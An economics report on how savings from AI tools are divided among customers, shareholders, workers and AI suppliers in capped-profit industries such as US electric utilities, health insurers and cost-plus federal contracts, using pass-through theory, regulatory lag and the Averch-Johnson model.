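# Who Gains When AI Cuts Costs in Industries with Capped Profits

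## How profit caps work and who can receive a saving

A margin cap limits a company's profit to a certain return on its capital, share of its revenue or fee on its costs. In the United States, margin caps apply to investor-owned electric utilities, a large part of private health insurance and some government purchasing. Each cap has a cost base, which is the costs or assets that determine the permitted profit or price.

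In an ordinary market, a company that cuts its costs can usually keep some of the saving, at least for a while. Under a margin cap, spending less may reduce the amount on which its profit is based. This makes capped industries an odd setting for AI, whose main attraction is lower cost. Utilities now use AI to decide which equipment to maintain first and to forecast demand, according to *Google supersizes PJM VPP* (2026) in the trade newsletter Utility Dive. *AI's Uncertain Cost Effects in Health Care* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes health care companies using it to read diagnostic images, handle back-office work and catch fraud.

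### Three kinds of cap

A household's electric company works under a cap on its return on capital. *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a manual from NARUC, the association of US state utility regulators, defines the revenue requirement, or the yearly income a regulator allows, as operating costs plus depreciation, taxes and an authorized rate of return on the rate base. The rate base is the utility's invested capital less depreciation. With a rate base of $1 billion and an authorized return of 7%, a utility may plan on $70 million a year for its lenders and shareholders. Customers repay wages and maintenance dollar for dollar, with no profit added. Only capital earns a return, which encourages utilities to build, as Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* explains.

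Health insurers may keep only a limited share of the premiums they collect. They must spend at least 80% of premium income on medical care and quality improvement for policies that families buy themselves, and at least 85% for large-employer policies. In an example from the California Health Care Foundation (CHCF), an insurer that collects $100 million and spends $80 million on care just meets the 80% minimum, and the other $20 million has to cover its offices, sales force and profit. An insurer that spends less than the minimum owes its customers a rebate.

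A builder who redoes a kitchen for labor and materials plus 10% is charging a fee on top of cost. Governments make similar deals when they buy work whose cost is hard to predict, such as early research. But *Part 16* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs US federal purchasing, forbids a fee that grows as a percentage of cost. One common substitute is a fee that the two sides fix in dollars at the start.

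### Who can end up with the money

Customers are the obvious candidates to receive a saving, but they are a mixed group. A utility regulator sets the revenue requirement and then divides it among homes, shops and factories, so a saving can reach one group and miss another. A rebate on a workplace health plan may go partly to the employer. The taxpayer is the ultimate customer on a government contract.

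Shareholders gain when costs fall but prices do not, or when a company earning less than its cap uses the saving to raise its profit toward the cap.

Staff and managers might receive their share of a saving as higher pay, larger bonuses or a lighter workload. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reviews controlled studies in which AI helped less experienced workers most, but warns that better performance on a task does not show that the employer will pay the surplus to the worker. That depends more on competition and bargaining power. A profit cap may help workers bargain a little, because owners lose less by granting a raise if customers reimburse wages and the regulator or purchasing agency accepts the expense.

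The companies that sell the AI can also receive part of a saving. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines a company that provides a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) and the firms that adapt it for their own products. In the paper, a fall in the cost of computing always raises the provider's profit and always benefits consumers. But while computing costs remain above a certain threshold, the profits of the firms in between fall as computing gets cheaper. The paper does not include margin caps, but it shows that the firm using the AI is not guaranteed a share of the gain.

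When an AI supplier's costs fall, households benefit only if both the supplier and the utility pass on at least some of the saving. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, shows that the share reaching households is the product of the shares each company passes on. If the supplier passes on half and the utility passes on everything it receives, households get half.

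Sometimes the supplier is an affiliate, a company with the same owner as the regulated firm. RBB expects a combined group in an ordinary market to move inputs between its divisions at cost, since a markup charged by one division to another earns the group nothing. That reasoning fails when the cap covers the regulated firm but not the affiliate. The regulated firm records the affiliate's price as a cost and recovers it from customers, so the markup becomes profit for the affiliate.

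A saving may also go back into the firm's cost base as new spending, so that nobody outside the firm receives it. *How insurers can turn tech spend into a reinvestment engine*, by Beaver, Chukwueke and colleagues, from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, reports that US health insurers' administrative costs rose from $72 billion in 2014 to $131 billion in 2024, a period of heavy technology investment. Costs rose despite any savings from the technology. Inflation and changes in enrollment probably account for some of the rise, and these totals don't show what insurers would have spent without the technology.

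### What happens without a cap

To judge what a profit cap does, we need to know where a saving would go without it. Economists measure this with pass-through, the share of a cost change that reaches customers as a price change. If a company's unit cost falls by $1 and its price falls by 50 cents, pass-through is 50%.

Under perfect competition, with a constant cost for each extra unit, pass-through is 100%, because a firm that held its price above the new, lower cost would lose its customers to a rival. A monopolist has no such rival. If demand is linear, meaning that every dollar off the price brings in the same number of extra sales, the monopolist's most profitable price is halfway between the unit cost and the highest price any buyer would pay. If that highest price is $300 and the unit costs $100, the monopolist charges $200. If the cost falls to $90, the best price becomes $195, so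 the customer gets $5 of the $10 saving.

These two figures, 100% and 50%, are special cases of a formula that Ritz (2019), in *Does competition increase pass-through?*, derives for every degree of competition:

pass-through = 1 / [1 + (ε − θ)η + θ(1 − ξ)]

Here θ measures market power, from 0 under perfect competition to 1 under monopoly, and ε is the price sensitivity of demand. η is the percentage by which the cost of an extra unit rises when output rises by 1%, and ξ measures how far the demand curve bends (0 for a straight line). If the cost of an extra unit is constant (η = 0), the formula gives 100% under perfect competition (θ = 0) and 50% under monopoly with a straight-line demand curve (θ = 1, ξ = 0).

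The formula matters because costs are often not constant. A lower price increases sales, and if the extra units cost more to make, the increase offsets part of the saving, so less of it reaches customers. With a straight demand curve and ε equal to 2, competitive firms and a monopolist both pass on a third of the saving when η is 1. When η is 2, competitive firms pass on 20% and the monopolist 25%, which reverses the usual ranking. A firm already at full capacity passes on almost nothing. Constant cost is a fair first guess for office work that software can do at any volume, but a poor one for a crowded power network.

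The 100% figure also depends on the saving reaching the whole industry. RBB finds no scope for pass-through under perfect competition when only one firm's costs fall, because the market sets the price and the firm keeps the difference until others catch up. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models how that advantage disappears. Each firm expects to win market share by automating more than its rivals, but when all of them do it, they all expand and none gains share, while buyers get more for each dollar. A local electric monopoly has no rivals to catch up with it, so its customers have to rely on the regulator.

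The theory also deals mainly with marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. If an AI tool cuts head office costs, the saving is the same however much the firm sells, so a textbook monopolist would not change its price. But a regulator that sets prices from total costs counts those costs too. A cap can therefore pass on to customers a saving that an unregulated monopolist would have kept.

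### A tool that saves $10 million a year

If a company has yearly costs of $100 million and a rule lets it charge cost plus 10%, its customers pay $110 million and its profit is $10 million. Suppose an AI tool lowers its costs to $90 million, including the cost of the tool, and its sales volume stays the same. The rule then lets the company charge $99 million, so its profit drops to $9 million.

Customers therefore gain $11 million from a $10 million saving, a pass-through of 110%, and the company that found the saving loses $1 million in profit. With a markup of m, customers gain (1 + m) times the saving and the firm loses m times the saving. RBB likewise finds that a firm that keeps a constant percentage margin changes its price by more dollars than its cost has changed, in the ratio of price to cost. The company's profit stays at about 9.1% of sales, but its sales are lower.

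| What happens to the $10 million | Cost ($m) | Price ($m) | Profit ($m) | Customers' gain ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 110 | 10 | – |
| 10% markup | 90 | 99 | 9 | 11 |
| Fixed fee of $10m | 90 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Price frozen until the next review | 90 | 110 | 20 | 0 |
| 10% markup, and the firm spends the $10m elsewhere | 100 | 110 | 10 | 0, plus whatever the spending bought |

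Small changes to the rule can greatly change who receives the saving. With a fixed fee, customers receive exactly the amount saved and the company's profit stays the same, so it has no reason to resist the tool and little reason to look for one. FAR's *Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts* (2026) states that this type of contract gives the contractor "only a minimum incentive to control costs". If the price stays frozen at $110 million, profit doubles to $20 million and customers receive none of the saving until the next review.

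The outcome in the last row is the easiest to overlook. For example, the company saves $10 million on claims clerks or meter readers and spends it on consultants, a new building or better service. Cost, price and profit then return to their original levels. Nobody has asked customers whether they would rather have lower bills, though some of the spending may be worth having and they may even prefer it.

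The markup rule also gives the company little reason to negotiate a lower fee for the AI tool, because a higher fee raises its profit. Suppose the $10 million is the saving before the AI supplier's fee, and the supplier charges $4 million. Costs are then $94 million, the price under the markup rule is $103.4 million and profit is $9.4 million, compared with $9 million if the tool were free. At a fee of $10 million, the supplier collects the whole saving and the company's profit returns to $10 million.

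Real caps resemble the markup rule to different degrees. An insurer at its 80% minimum comes close, since its permitted overhead and profit grow with its spending on care. A federal contractor with a fixed fee belongs in the third row of the table. A utility that saves on operating costs also belongs there once the regulator has reset prices, because those costs never earned a return.

### Three questions to ask of any cap

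Who receives a saving under a particular rule depends on what the cost base is, whether the cap binds, and when the cap is reset.

The cost base determines whether a saving affects profit and how fast it reaches prices. Oxera (2015), an economics consultancy, gave an example for utilities that had overpaid for equipment, and the same arithmetic applies to savings. If a utility avoids an operating cost of 100, its allowed revenue falls by 100 in that year. If it avoids a capital purchase of 100 that would have lasted ten years and earned a 10% return, its allowed revenue falls by only 20 in the first year, made up of 10 of depreciation and 10 of return. The two reductions have the same present value, but customers receive the second over ten years. AI that helps a utility choose which equipment to maintain could produce either kind of saving, by cutting crew hours or by delaying a replacement.

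A cap binds when it holds profit below what the firm would otherwise earn, and many caps do not bind. Suppose the company with costs of $100 million faces competition that holds its price to $104 million, well under the permitted $110 million. The tool cuts its costs to $90 million, so it may now charge at most $99 million. If competition does not force the price lower, the company charges $99 million. Customers gain $5 million, and profit rises from $4 million to $9 million. A firm earning less than its cap allows therefore has a reason to cut costs until the cap binds.

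According to *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates*, an analysis by McGough, Ortaliza and Cox (2026) for the health research group KFF, US health insurers spent on average 93% of premiums on claims in the individual market in 2025, 87% in the small-group market and 91% in the large-group market. The legal minimums are 80%, 80% and 85%, and the averages would be higher if they included adjustments for taxes and quality spending. The typical insurer therefore has room to keep a saving. Insurers nonetheless expect to pay about $759 million in rebates in 2026, partly because the calculation covers three years and some insurers earned well in 2023 and 2024. The minimums do not apply to plans that employers fund directly, which cover about two-thirds of people with workplace insurance.

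When a profit cap is slack, customers depend on competition to pass savings on to them, and an AEI commentator doubts that competition among insurers helps them much. The commentator argues that employers and workers care more about a wide choice of doctors than about cost, and that insurers can profit as easily when costs are high as when they are low. This is only one commentator's view, but it is a reason not to assume that savings under a slack cap will lower premiums.

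The frozen-price row of the table applies until the regulator next resets prices. Oxera says pass-through can reach 100% where a regulator resets revenue to match costs, often every year, but is low or even zero while a pure price cap is in force. US utilities fall in between. A rate case, in which a regulator reviews a utility's costs and sets its prices, may happen when conditions change, or a plan may fix rates for several years. Some formulas adjust prices annually, and surcharges called riders let utilities recover particular costs between cases. Some states use incentive plans for electricity distributors, and Joskow, an economist who studies utility regulation, finds that formal reviews under these plans are typically three to five years apart. The company whose tool saves $10 million a year could therefore keep $30 million to $50 million before customers see a lower price.

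## Who keeps a saving until prices are next reviewed

An AI tool that lasts keeps saving a utility money after the regulator lowers prices, but customers get the benefit from then on. The company's share of a lasting saving depends mostly on regulatory lag, the time between a change in costs and the next price reset.

### How the test year creates a delay

A rate case uses the costs of one year, called the test year, to set prices for the years that follow. According to Joskow and Schmalensee (2024), in *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.*, regulators may use the latest full year of actual costs, adjusted for known changes, or a forecast for the period when the new prices will apply. Utility Dive explains the case for using actual costs, which is that productivity gains should offset inflation, so next year's costs should be close to last year's.

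A utility collects twelve months of figures, and regulators then spend nine to ten months reviewing them, according to the MOST Policy Initiative, a nonprofit. The new prices generally last until the next review.

Suppose a utility's test year is 2026, and the regulator reviews that year's costs during 2027 to set prices from January 2028. Those prices last until January 2031, when prices based on 2029 costs replace them. In January 2027, the utility starts using an AI tool that cuts its costs by $10 million a year. The prices charged in 2027 and the 2026 costs used to set the next prices both include that $10 million, so customers keep paying it until the end of 2030. The utility keeps the saving for four years, although the reviews are only three years apart.

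A regulator that hears about the tool during the review can adjust the figures for it. A forecast test year might also account for the saving early, but the regulator would then rely heavily on the utility's estimate of what the tool will do.

### The firm's share of a permanent saving

Money that arrives later is worth less, so the useful comparison is between present values. At an interest rate r, a saving of S dollars a year that lasts forever is worth S/r today, if we count each year's saving at the end of the year. At 8%, $10 million a year is worth $125 million. The first T years of the saving are worth

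(S/r) × [1 − (1 + r)^(−T)]

If prices fall after T years, the firm keeps this amount and customers get the rest. Dividing by S/r gives the share that the firm keeps:

firm's share = 1 − (1 + r)^(−T)

The size of the saving drops out, and only the interest rate and the number of years matter.

| Years until prices fall | Firm's share at 8% | Firm's gain ($m) | Customers' gain ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
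| 1 | 7% | 9 | 116 |
| 3 | 21% | 26 | 99 |
| 5 | 32% | 40 | 85 |
| 10 | 54% | 67 | 58 |

The firm would need about nine years between reviews to keep half of the saving's value. The result does not depend much on the choice of 8% as the discount rate. In US electric rate cases since 2020, the average authorized return on the whole rate base was 7.12% (Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, *Ratemaking for a Reliable Grid*, 2026). At that rate the saving is worth $140 million in total, and three years of it are worth about $26 million.

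A firm may turn down a worthwhile tool if it has an upfront cost, such as cleaning up old records, rebuilding software or retraining crews. Suppose the cost is $60 million, prices have just been reset, and the next reset is three years away. The firm and its customers together would gain $65 million after the cost, but the firm would spend $60 million to get $26 million, so it turns the project down. Unless it can recover the cost from customers, it would reject the same project at any cost between $26 million and $125 million. In effect, a three-year lag makes the firm require a project to pay for itself within three years.

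When a utility decides whether to invest, only the cost it can't recover from customers counts. If the regulator lets it charge customers for $40 million of the $60 million, the utility spends $20 million of its own money to earn $26 million, so it goes ahead.

Joskow and Schmalensee list fuel, purchased power and energy efficiency programs among the expenses that are usually passed into prices automatically, without waiting for a review. A utility therefore keeps none of the savings from an AI forecast that helps it buy less expensive power, but it keeps several years of savings from a tool that reduces spending on maintenance crews' wages. The utility may choose the second tool even if the first would save more.

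Formula rate plans use yearly adjustments to extend the same treatment to nearly everything the utility spends. For this reason, Joskow and Schmalensee think the plans give utilities poor incentives. Some of these plans change prices only when the company's return moves outside a set range, which lets the company gain a little from its savings.

### AI savings that grow, expire or wait

The formula assumes that a saving arrives all at once and lasts forever, but AI savings may be temporary and may arrive gradually. A company might automate one kind of paperwork this year and another the next, as the software improves and staff learn to use it.

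Suppose the same tool saves $2 million in its first year, $4 million in its second, and so on up to $10 million from the fifth year. Prices reset to the latest costs every three years. The firm keeps the first $2 million step for three years, the second for two, the third for one, the fourth for three and the fifth for two. Its gain is worth about $17 million out of $108 million, or 16%, compared with 21% when the whole saving starts on the first day. Customers get a larger share when savings grow gradually, because many of the steps come shortly before a review.

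Tools that become obsolete quickly have the opposite effect. If a tool starts working just after a price reset and lasts three years, the firm keeps everything it saves. It then buys the tool if it costs less than $26 million and not otherwise, which is also the best decision for everybody. If a tool lasts five years, the firm keeps 65% of the value.

The incentive to renew the tool is just as strong. Once prices assume the lower cost, a firm that lets the tool lapse pays an extra $10 million a year that customers do not cover until the next reset. Regulatory lag therefore favors subscriptions and short-lived software over a large one-time reorganization of the company's data, which might save money for decades.

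The timing of a purchase can matter as much as the tool's life. If the utility with a 2026 test year starts the tool in January 2026, the saving appears in the test year and prices fall in January 2028, so the utility keeps two years of savings, worth $18 million. If it waits until January 2027, it keeps four years of savings, worth $31 million after discounting for the wait. Waiting earns the utility $13 million more but costs its customers $22 million, because the savings the tool would have made in 2026 are lost.

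The temptation to wait covers most of the cycle. If prices reset every three years directly to current costs, with r at 8%, a firm offered a free tool does better by waiting for the next reset unless the last one was less than about seven months ago. Falling AI prices would be another reason to wait. But a firm may hesitate to hold back a tool that its staff are asking for, or worry that the regulator will ask why its neighbors already use one. The calculation also assumes that the firm knows when the next review will come. Many US utilities have no fixed review date, but they usually start the case themselves, so they have a good idea of when it will be.

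### Why good results can lead to harder terms

So far we have assumed that the regulator takes back only the savings it can see. If it also treats one saving as evidence that more are possible, a firm has a further reason to be cautious about cutting costs. The ratchet effect is this reluctance to cut costs because lower costs now will lead to lower permitted prices later.

The theory began with planned economies, where officials used one period's results to set the next period's targets. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) models an enterprise that knows the planner's rule for revising its targets and weighs the reward for better results now against the harder targets that will follow.

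*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) drops this assumption because planners rarely bind themselves in practice. In the 1983 version, a firm is either very productive or less so, and only the firm knows which. The planner pays it a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of output, watches what it does, and then sets new terms for a second period. A productive firm that works at its full ability reveals that ability, and the planner's new terms leave it no surplus. If it produces only as much as a less productive firm would, it loses some profit now but can earn a surplus later. It hides its ability when the later surplus, discounted to the present, exceeds the profit it gives up.

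The planner can respond with a larger bonus in the first period, which makes hiding more expensive. It would do at least as well by committing in advance to a way of revising the terms. Freixas and colleagues suggest that planners don't do this because they can change the terms whenever they like, a successor may ignore the promise, and detailed long-term plans are costly to write. Utility commissioners also serve limited terms, so a promise to let a company keep its AI savings for ten years would have to survive several changes of membership.

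Tirole and Laffont (1988) studied a setting closer to a rate case, in which the regulator sees the firm's cost or profit but not its ability or effort. When the regulator offers a series of short contracts, the ratchet effect leads firms of different efficiency to behave alike. If companies using AI do the same, a regulator that sees small savings at every company cannot tell whether the tools are weak or the companies are holding back.

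Suppose that at the first review the regulator sees the $10 million saving, decides that the company could have saved $15 million, and sets prices accordingly. If the company cannot save the other $5 million, it loses that sum every year until the next review. Its total gain from the tool drops from $26 million to about $16 million.

Ordinary US rate cases probably do not often work this way. They start from the company's actual costs, and Joskow and Schmalensee report that regulators usually disallow only small amounts and compare costs across companies less often than they should. A company that cuts its costs by $10 million can therefore expect the next review to lower its prices enough to reduce its revenue by about $10 million, which limits its gain but does not penalize it for the cut.

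Evidence from inside companies also suggests that the ratchet effect is weaker than the theory implies. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024) uses nine annual surveys, from 2011 to 2019, of the performance targets that managers face. Targets rose after good results, but managers then found the new targets easier to meet, which is the opposite of what the ratchet effect predicts. Employers seem to have set targets below what good performers could achieve. They have more freedom to do this than a commission that must defend its prices in public, so the finding does not apply directly to utilities.

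### An incentive that nobody planned

Regulators did not design regulatory lag as a reward for cutting costs. Joskow (1974), in *Inflation and Environmental Concern*, found that about a third of the utilities studied had no formal rate review between 1958 and 1972, and another third had only one. By the formula above, a utility that made a permanent saving in 1958 and faced no review for fifteen years would have kept about 68% of the saving's value.

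Joskow argued, according to *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism*, that regulators cared more about the prices customers paid than about a company's rate of return. On that view, a utility with falling costs could keep its prices the same and earn more without drawing much attention.

The economist Alfred Kahn argued in 1971 that the delay before prices are reviewed was a benefit, because companies keep the profits of good performance for a while and bear the losses of bad performance. Joskow and Schmalensee quote Kahn with approval, but conclude that the delay arose because institutions wanted fewer formal reviews, probably for administrative convenience. Its length therefore has no connection to how long a company needs to recover the cost of a new AI tool.

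The time until the next review also depends partly on the company. Some states set prices at fixed intervals, such as every two years, but in many others utilities can generally ask for new prices at any time (Ellis 2025, *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital*). A company has a strong reason to ask when its costs are rising and none when they are falling. The regulator can open a case too, and according to Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Regulatory Lag*, not knowing when the next review will come can itself encourage a company to contain its costs.

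Costs have often risen, and a price fixed in dollars then hurts the company. According to *A Sequential Mechanism for Direct Price Regulation*, there is a best pace of cost-cutting, beyond which new technology costs more than it saves. If inflation raises costs faster than that, the company cannot avoid losing money between reviews. *Regulatory lag fallacy* objects to using lag as an incentive on similar grounds, since the amount that inflation adds to costs is unrelated to the amount that efficiency can remove. The objection is right about the company's total profit, but a company that is losing money still keeps each extra dollar it saves until prices change. It therefore still has an incentive to cut costs, though losses bring the next filing closer.

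Rising costs also change who receives the AI saving. Suppose the regulator has just set prices to cover costs of $100 million, and the utility's other costs rise by $4 million every year. With the tool, its costs are $94 million in the first year, $98 million in the second and $102 million in the third. The utility earns an extra $6 million in the first year and $2 million in the second, and it files in time to get new prices for the third. Over the first two years, the tool saves $20 million, of which the utility keeps $8 million.

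If the utility would otherwise have won a price increase every year, customers have gained the other $12 million by avoiding those increases. Their bills never fell, so they may not know they gained anything. If the utility would have had to absorb some of the cost increases itself, its own gain is larger than $8 million.

US utilities have recently been closer to this situation than to that of the 1960s, when rate cases were rare. Joskow and Schmalensee report that rate cases became rare again in the 1990s, then more frequent from 2000 through 2022 because of inflation, higher interest rates and new obligations. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, which defends the present system of setting returns, finds that electric utilities' earned returns on equity have fallen further below the authorized level in recent years. A utility earning less than its authorized return can keep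 an AI saving, which brings it closer to its permitted profit. But if other costs still force it to file a rate case every year or two, it keeps only 7% to 14% of a permanent saving.

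## Utilities that earn a return on capital

Regulators let a utility charge customers a return on the money it invests for as long as the asset lasts. When the utility cuts wages or maintenance bills, it profits from the savings for a few years at most. AI that saves customers the same amount can therefore raise or lower the utility's profit, depending on whether it reduces operating costs or investment.

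### What a dollar of spending earns

Regulators calculate the revenue requirement with this formula:

revenue requirement = O + D + T + s × B

O is operating costs, D is depreciation, T is taxes, B is the rate base and s is the authorized rate of return. That rate is an average of the interest rate the utility pays its lenders and the return on equity the regulator allows its shareholders. *The Untapped Grid* (Hledik, Lam and Peters, 2026), a study by the consultancy Brattle, assumes that a typical US utility gets half its money from shareholders, that its authorized return on equity is 9.8%, and that s is 7.1%. Those figures imply an interest rate of 4.4% on its debt.

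If a utility spends $100 million on repair crews, customers pay $100 million more, and the money goes to the crews. If it instead spends $100 million on a substation that lasts 20 years, customers repay the cost in equal parts over that time and also pay a return on the unpaid balance.

| $ million | Repays the spending | Interest to lenders | Return to shareholders | Customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
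| Repair crews, one year | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Substation, year 1 | 5 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 12.1 |
| Substation, year 10 | 5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 8.9 |
| Substation, year 20 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.4 |
| Substation, all 20 years | 100 | 23 | 51 | 175 |

The table leaves out taxes, which add to the customers' bill because the utility pays income tax on its shareholders' return.

Some or all of the $51 million compensates shareholders for putting up $50 million that they could have invested elsewhere. The cost of equity is the lowest return that would persuade them to invest, given the risk. If it is also 9.8%, the substation leaves them no better off. If it is 7.8%, they receive two percentage points more than they needed, which comes to $1 million in the first year and about $10 million over the substation's life.

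A utility's incentive to build depends on the gap between its authorized return and its cost of equity. NARUC manuals suggest setting the two equal, so that a utility has no reason to prefer capital to operating spending (Wiser, Barbose and colleagues, 2026, *Electric Utility Distribution Costs*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory). Others, including Alfred Kahn, have argued for a somewhat higher return to encourage efficiency and innovation. In 2025, US electric utilities asked for an average return on equity of 10.6%, and regulators authorized 9.7%.

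### The Averch–Johnson model

Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, modeled a monopoly whose regulator limits its rate of return, and applied the model to the US telephone and telegraph industry. The firm chooses an amount of capital K and an amount of labor L, which together determine its revenue R. It pays a wage w for labor and a cost r for each dollar of capital. Its profit is

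profit = R − wL − rK

The regulator caps what remains after wages, as a share of capital:

(R − wL) / K ≤ s, with s greater than r

When the cap binds, the firm's profit is (s − r)K, so it can only earn more by using more capital. To solve the problem, attach a multiplier λ to the cap. It measures how much profit would rise if the regulator let the firm keep one more dollar after wages, and it lies between 0 and 1. The best choices of labor and capital then satisfy

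R_L = w

R_K = r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)

R_L and R_K are the extra revenue from one more unit of labor and of capital. An unregulated firm stops investing when another dollar of capital brings in just enough to cover its cost, r. The regulated firm continues past that point because s is greater than r, which makes the last term positive. It hires labor at the true wage but treats capital as cheaper than it is. The result is capital bias, meaning the firm uses more capital and less labor than the cheapest method of producing the same output would use.

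Suppose that capital and labor contribute equally to output, that sales rise 3% when the price falls 1%, and that the cost of capital is 7%. Without regulation, the firm would invest $1 billion and earn 14% on it.

| Authorized return | Cost of capital the firm acts on | Extra capital per unit of labor | Extra cost of the output | Profit above the cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (cap does not bind) | 7% | 0 | 0 | $70m |
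| 12% | 6% | 17% | 0.3% | $68m |
| 10% | 5% | 40% | 1.4% | $59m |
| 8% | 4% | 75% | 3.9% | $31m |

The bias toward capital gets worse as the authorized return falls toward the cost of capital. *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a university teaching note, lists the opposite belief among the common misreadings of the model. A firm with a generous cap barely has to change its behavior, while a firm with a tight one needs a lot of capital to justify any profit. If the authorized return is exactly 7%, equal to the cost of capital, the firm earns nothing above its costs whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer one method to another.

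Customers still do better under the tight cap. In this example, the price at an 8% authorized return is about 24% below the unregulated price, even though the firm wastes almost 4% of its costs.

In the model, a firm may also waste money on equipment that adds little or nothing to output, because the purchase makes its rate of return look lower. This practice is known as gold plating. Averch and Johnson added that a regulated firm may enter other regulated markets at a loss and drive out lower-cost competitors.

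### Objections to the model

The model assumes that the regulator always holds the return at s. In practice, prices stay fixed between rate cases, and a utility that overbuilds has to carry the cost until the next one. This regulatory lag discourages waste on capital as well as on wages. But many states have weakened this incentive. Wiser and colleagues report that 41 states have some mechanism for recovering the cost of new capital outside a general rate case, and some of these mechanisms let a utility charge customers during construction.

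Regulators can also refuse to let a utility charge for spending they consider imprudent. The bias would not matter much if they could always spot an unnecessary substation. But, as Wiser and colleagues point out, the utility holds the data regulators would need to do so, and many agencies are short of staff.

The bias reverses if the authorized return is below the cost of capital. Each dollar of investment then loses money for shareholders, so the utility would rather patch old equipment than replace it. This may happen when interest rates rise quickly after a rate case. The utility must keep serving its customers, so it would probably still build, but as little and as late as possible.

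For decades the evidence for the model was also thin. Economists compared regulated with unregulated states, or studied individual power plants or only a few companies, and surveys of this work found weak support.

### Evidence from four decades of rate cases

In *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) assembled a much larger dataset of the significant US electricity and gas rate cases decided from 1980 to 2022, about 3,600 in all. They matched the cases with the utilities' accounts where available.

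They first estimated how far authorized returns on equity exceeded the cost of equity. Nobody can observe the cost of equity directly, so they used the capital asset pricing model, a standard formula in finance:

cost of equity = risk-free rate + β × market risk premium

The market risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares in general, and β measures how strongly a company's shares move with the market. A risk-free rate of 4%, a β of 0.6 and a premium of 5% would give a cost of equity of 7%.

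In Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's central estimate, the authorized return was generally two to five percentage points above the cost of equity over the past three decades. Assumptions that favor the utilities reduce the gap to between half a point and two points. But those assumptions also imply that regulators set returns well below the cost of equity in the 1980s and 1990s, which they find implausible because utilities kept investing heavily. US authorized returns were also up to four points higher than those in the United Kingdom, where utilities still attract investment. However, the gap is only zero to one point when the benchmark is a return that moves by half of any change in US Treasury yields, as under a rule Vermont has used. The evidence supports the existence of a gap fairly well, but its size depends heavily on the benchmark.

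To test whether a larger gap leads to more capital, they compared the change in each utility's gap from one rate case to the next with the change in its capital, after removing trends common to all utilities. An extra percentage point in the gap was associated with about 3.4% more capital (margin of error roughly 1% to 6%), or about $270 million for a utility with $8 billion of plant. The rate base that regulators approved in the following case was 2.6% higher. Most of the clear increase was in local distribution equipment. Total operating costs did not clearly change, though the small part spent on running the distribution network rose by almost 5%.

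A utility may have asked for a higher return because it already had a large building program. Comparing each utility with itself does not rule this out. The data also do not distinguish new power lines from existing ones bought from another company.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that the excess cost to customers averages $7.2 billion a year in 2019 dollars, with a range of $3.1 billion to $10.6 billion. About $6.2 billion of the average is the excess return on capital that utilities would have owned anyway. Only about $1 billion comes from the additional capital, some of which is presumably useful. The excess cost is therefore mostly a transfer from customers to shareholders rather than waste. An AI tool that lets a utility avoid building one substation would leave nearly all of this transfer in place.

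The finding on capital fits the popular account of the bias better than the 1962 model, in which the bias gets worse as the gap between the allowed return and the cost of capital narrows. This is probably because the firm in Averch and Johnson's model chooses its own price, then adds capital to bring its rate of return down to the cap. A US utility charges the price its regulator sets and has to serve everyone who asks. It builds to earn the gap on each dollar invested, so a wider gap gives it more reason to build. If this is right, a regulator who lowers the authorized return also makes the utility less reluctant to adopt software that avoids construction.

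Timing accounts for some of the excess. Authorized returns rise fairly quickly when interest rates rise but fall more slowly when they drop. Utilities generally choose when to file a rate case, and a case that lasts one year longer is associated with a gap about 0.14 points larger. Utilities seem to leave favorable terms alone and reopen unfavorable ones.

Regulators may also allow higher returns when other costs are falling. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis find some evidence that authorized returns are higher, relative to Treasury yields, when wholesale energy is cheap. The effect is small and only marginally significant. Halving the wholesale price is associated with a spread over Treasury yields that is about 0.2 percentage points larger. Their text describes a far larger effect, but the regression uses the logarithm of the price, which implies the smaller figure. If regulators mainly watch the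 total bill, savings from AI could also lead them to allow higher returns.

The gap has become a political issue. Trabish (2026), in *Utility profits in the crosshairs amid affordability concerns*, reports that states are targeting returns on equity, and that many are watching a case in which Maryland's consumer advocate wants a lower return for the utility Pepco. Caruso (2026), a former head of the US Energy Information Administration, objects in *Jigar Shah blames the wrong target for rising electricity bills* that utility returns are trending down and are not evidence of national utility greed. The disagreement depends partly on the period being compared. Wiser and colleagues find that authorized returns are low by historical standards but have risen over the past five years, while the gap to other measures of the cost of capital has narrowed somewhat since 2020.

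### Two tools that save customers the same amount

If the AI tool that saves $10 million a year does so by cutting crew hours, and prices reset every three years, the utility's gain is worth about $26 million. After the next price review, its profit returns to what it would have been without the tool.

Some tools get more out of existing power lines. Grid operators traditionally limit the power on a line to a fixed, cautious level. With sensors and software, they can adjust the limit to the actual wind and temperature, because a cooler line can carry more. Hledik and colleagues report that this method, called dynamic line rating, gave the utility PPL 15% to 17% more capacity. Other tools forecast demand street by street, or shift the charging of electric cars to quiet hours, so that a utility can put off installing a larger transformer.

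If a tool of this kind avoids a $105 million project with a 20-year life, customers save the equivalent of $10 million a year, the same as before. But B is now $105 million smaller than it would have been. Shareholders give up a return of about $5 million in the first year and $54 million over 20 years, though they can invest their half of the money elsewhere. The present value of what they lose depends on the gap:

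| Authorized return on equity minus cost of equity | Shareholders' loss from the avoided project |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 |
| 2 points | $7m |
| 4 points | $15m |

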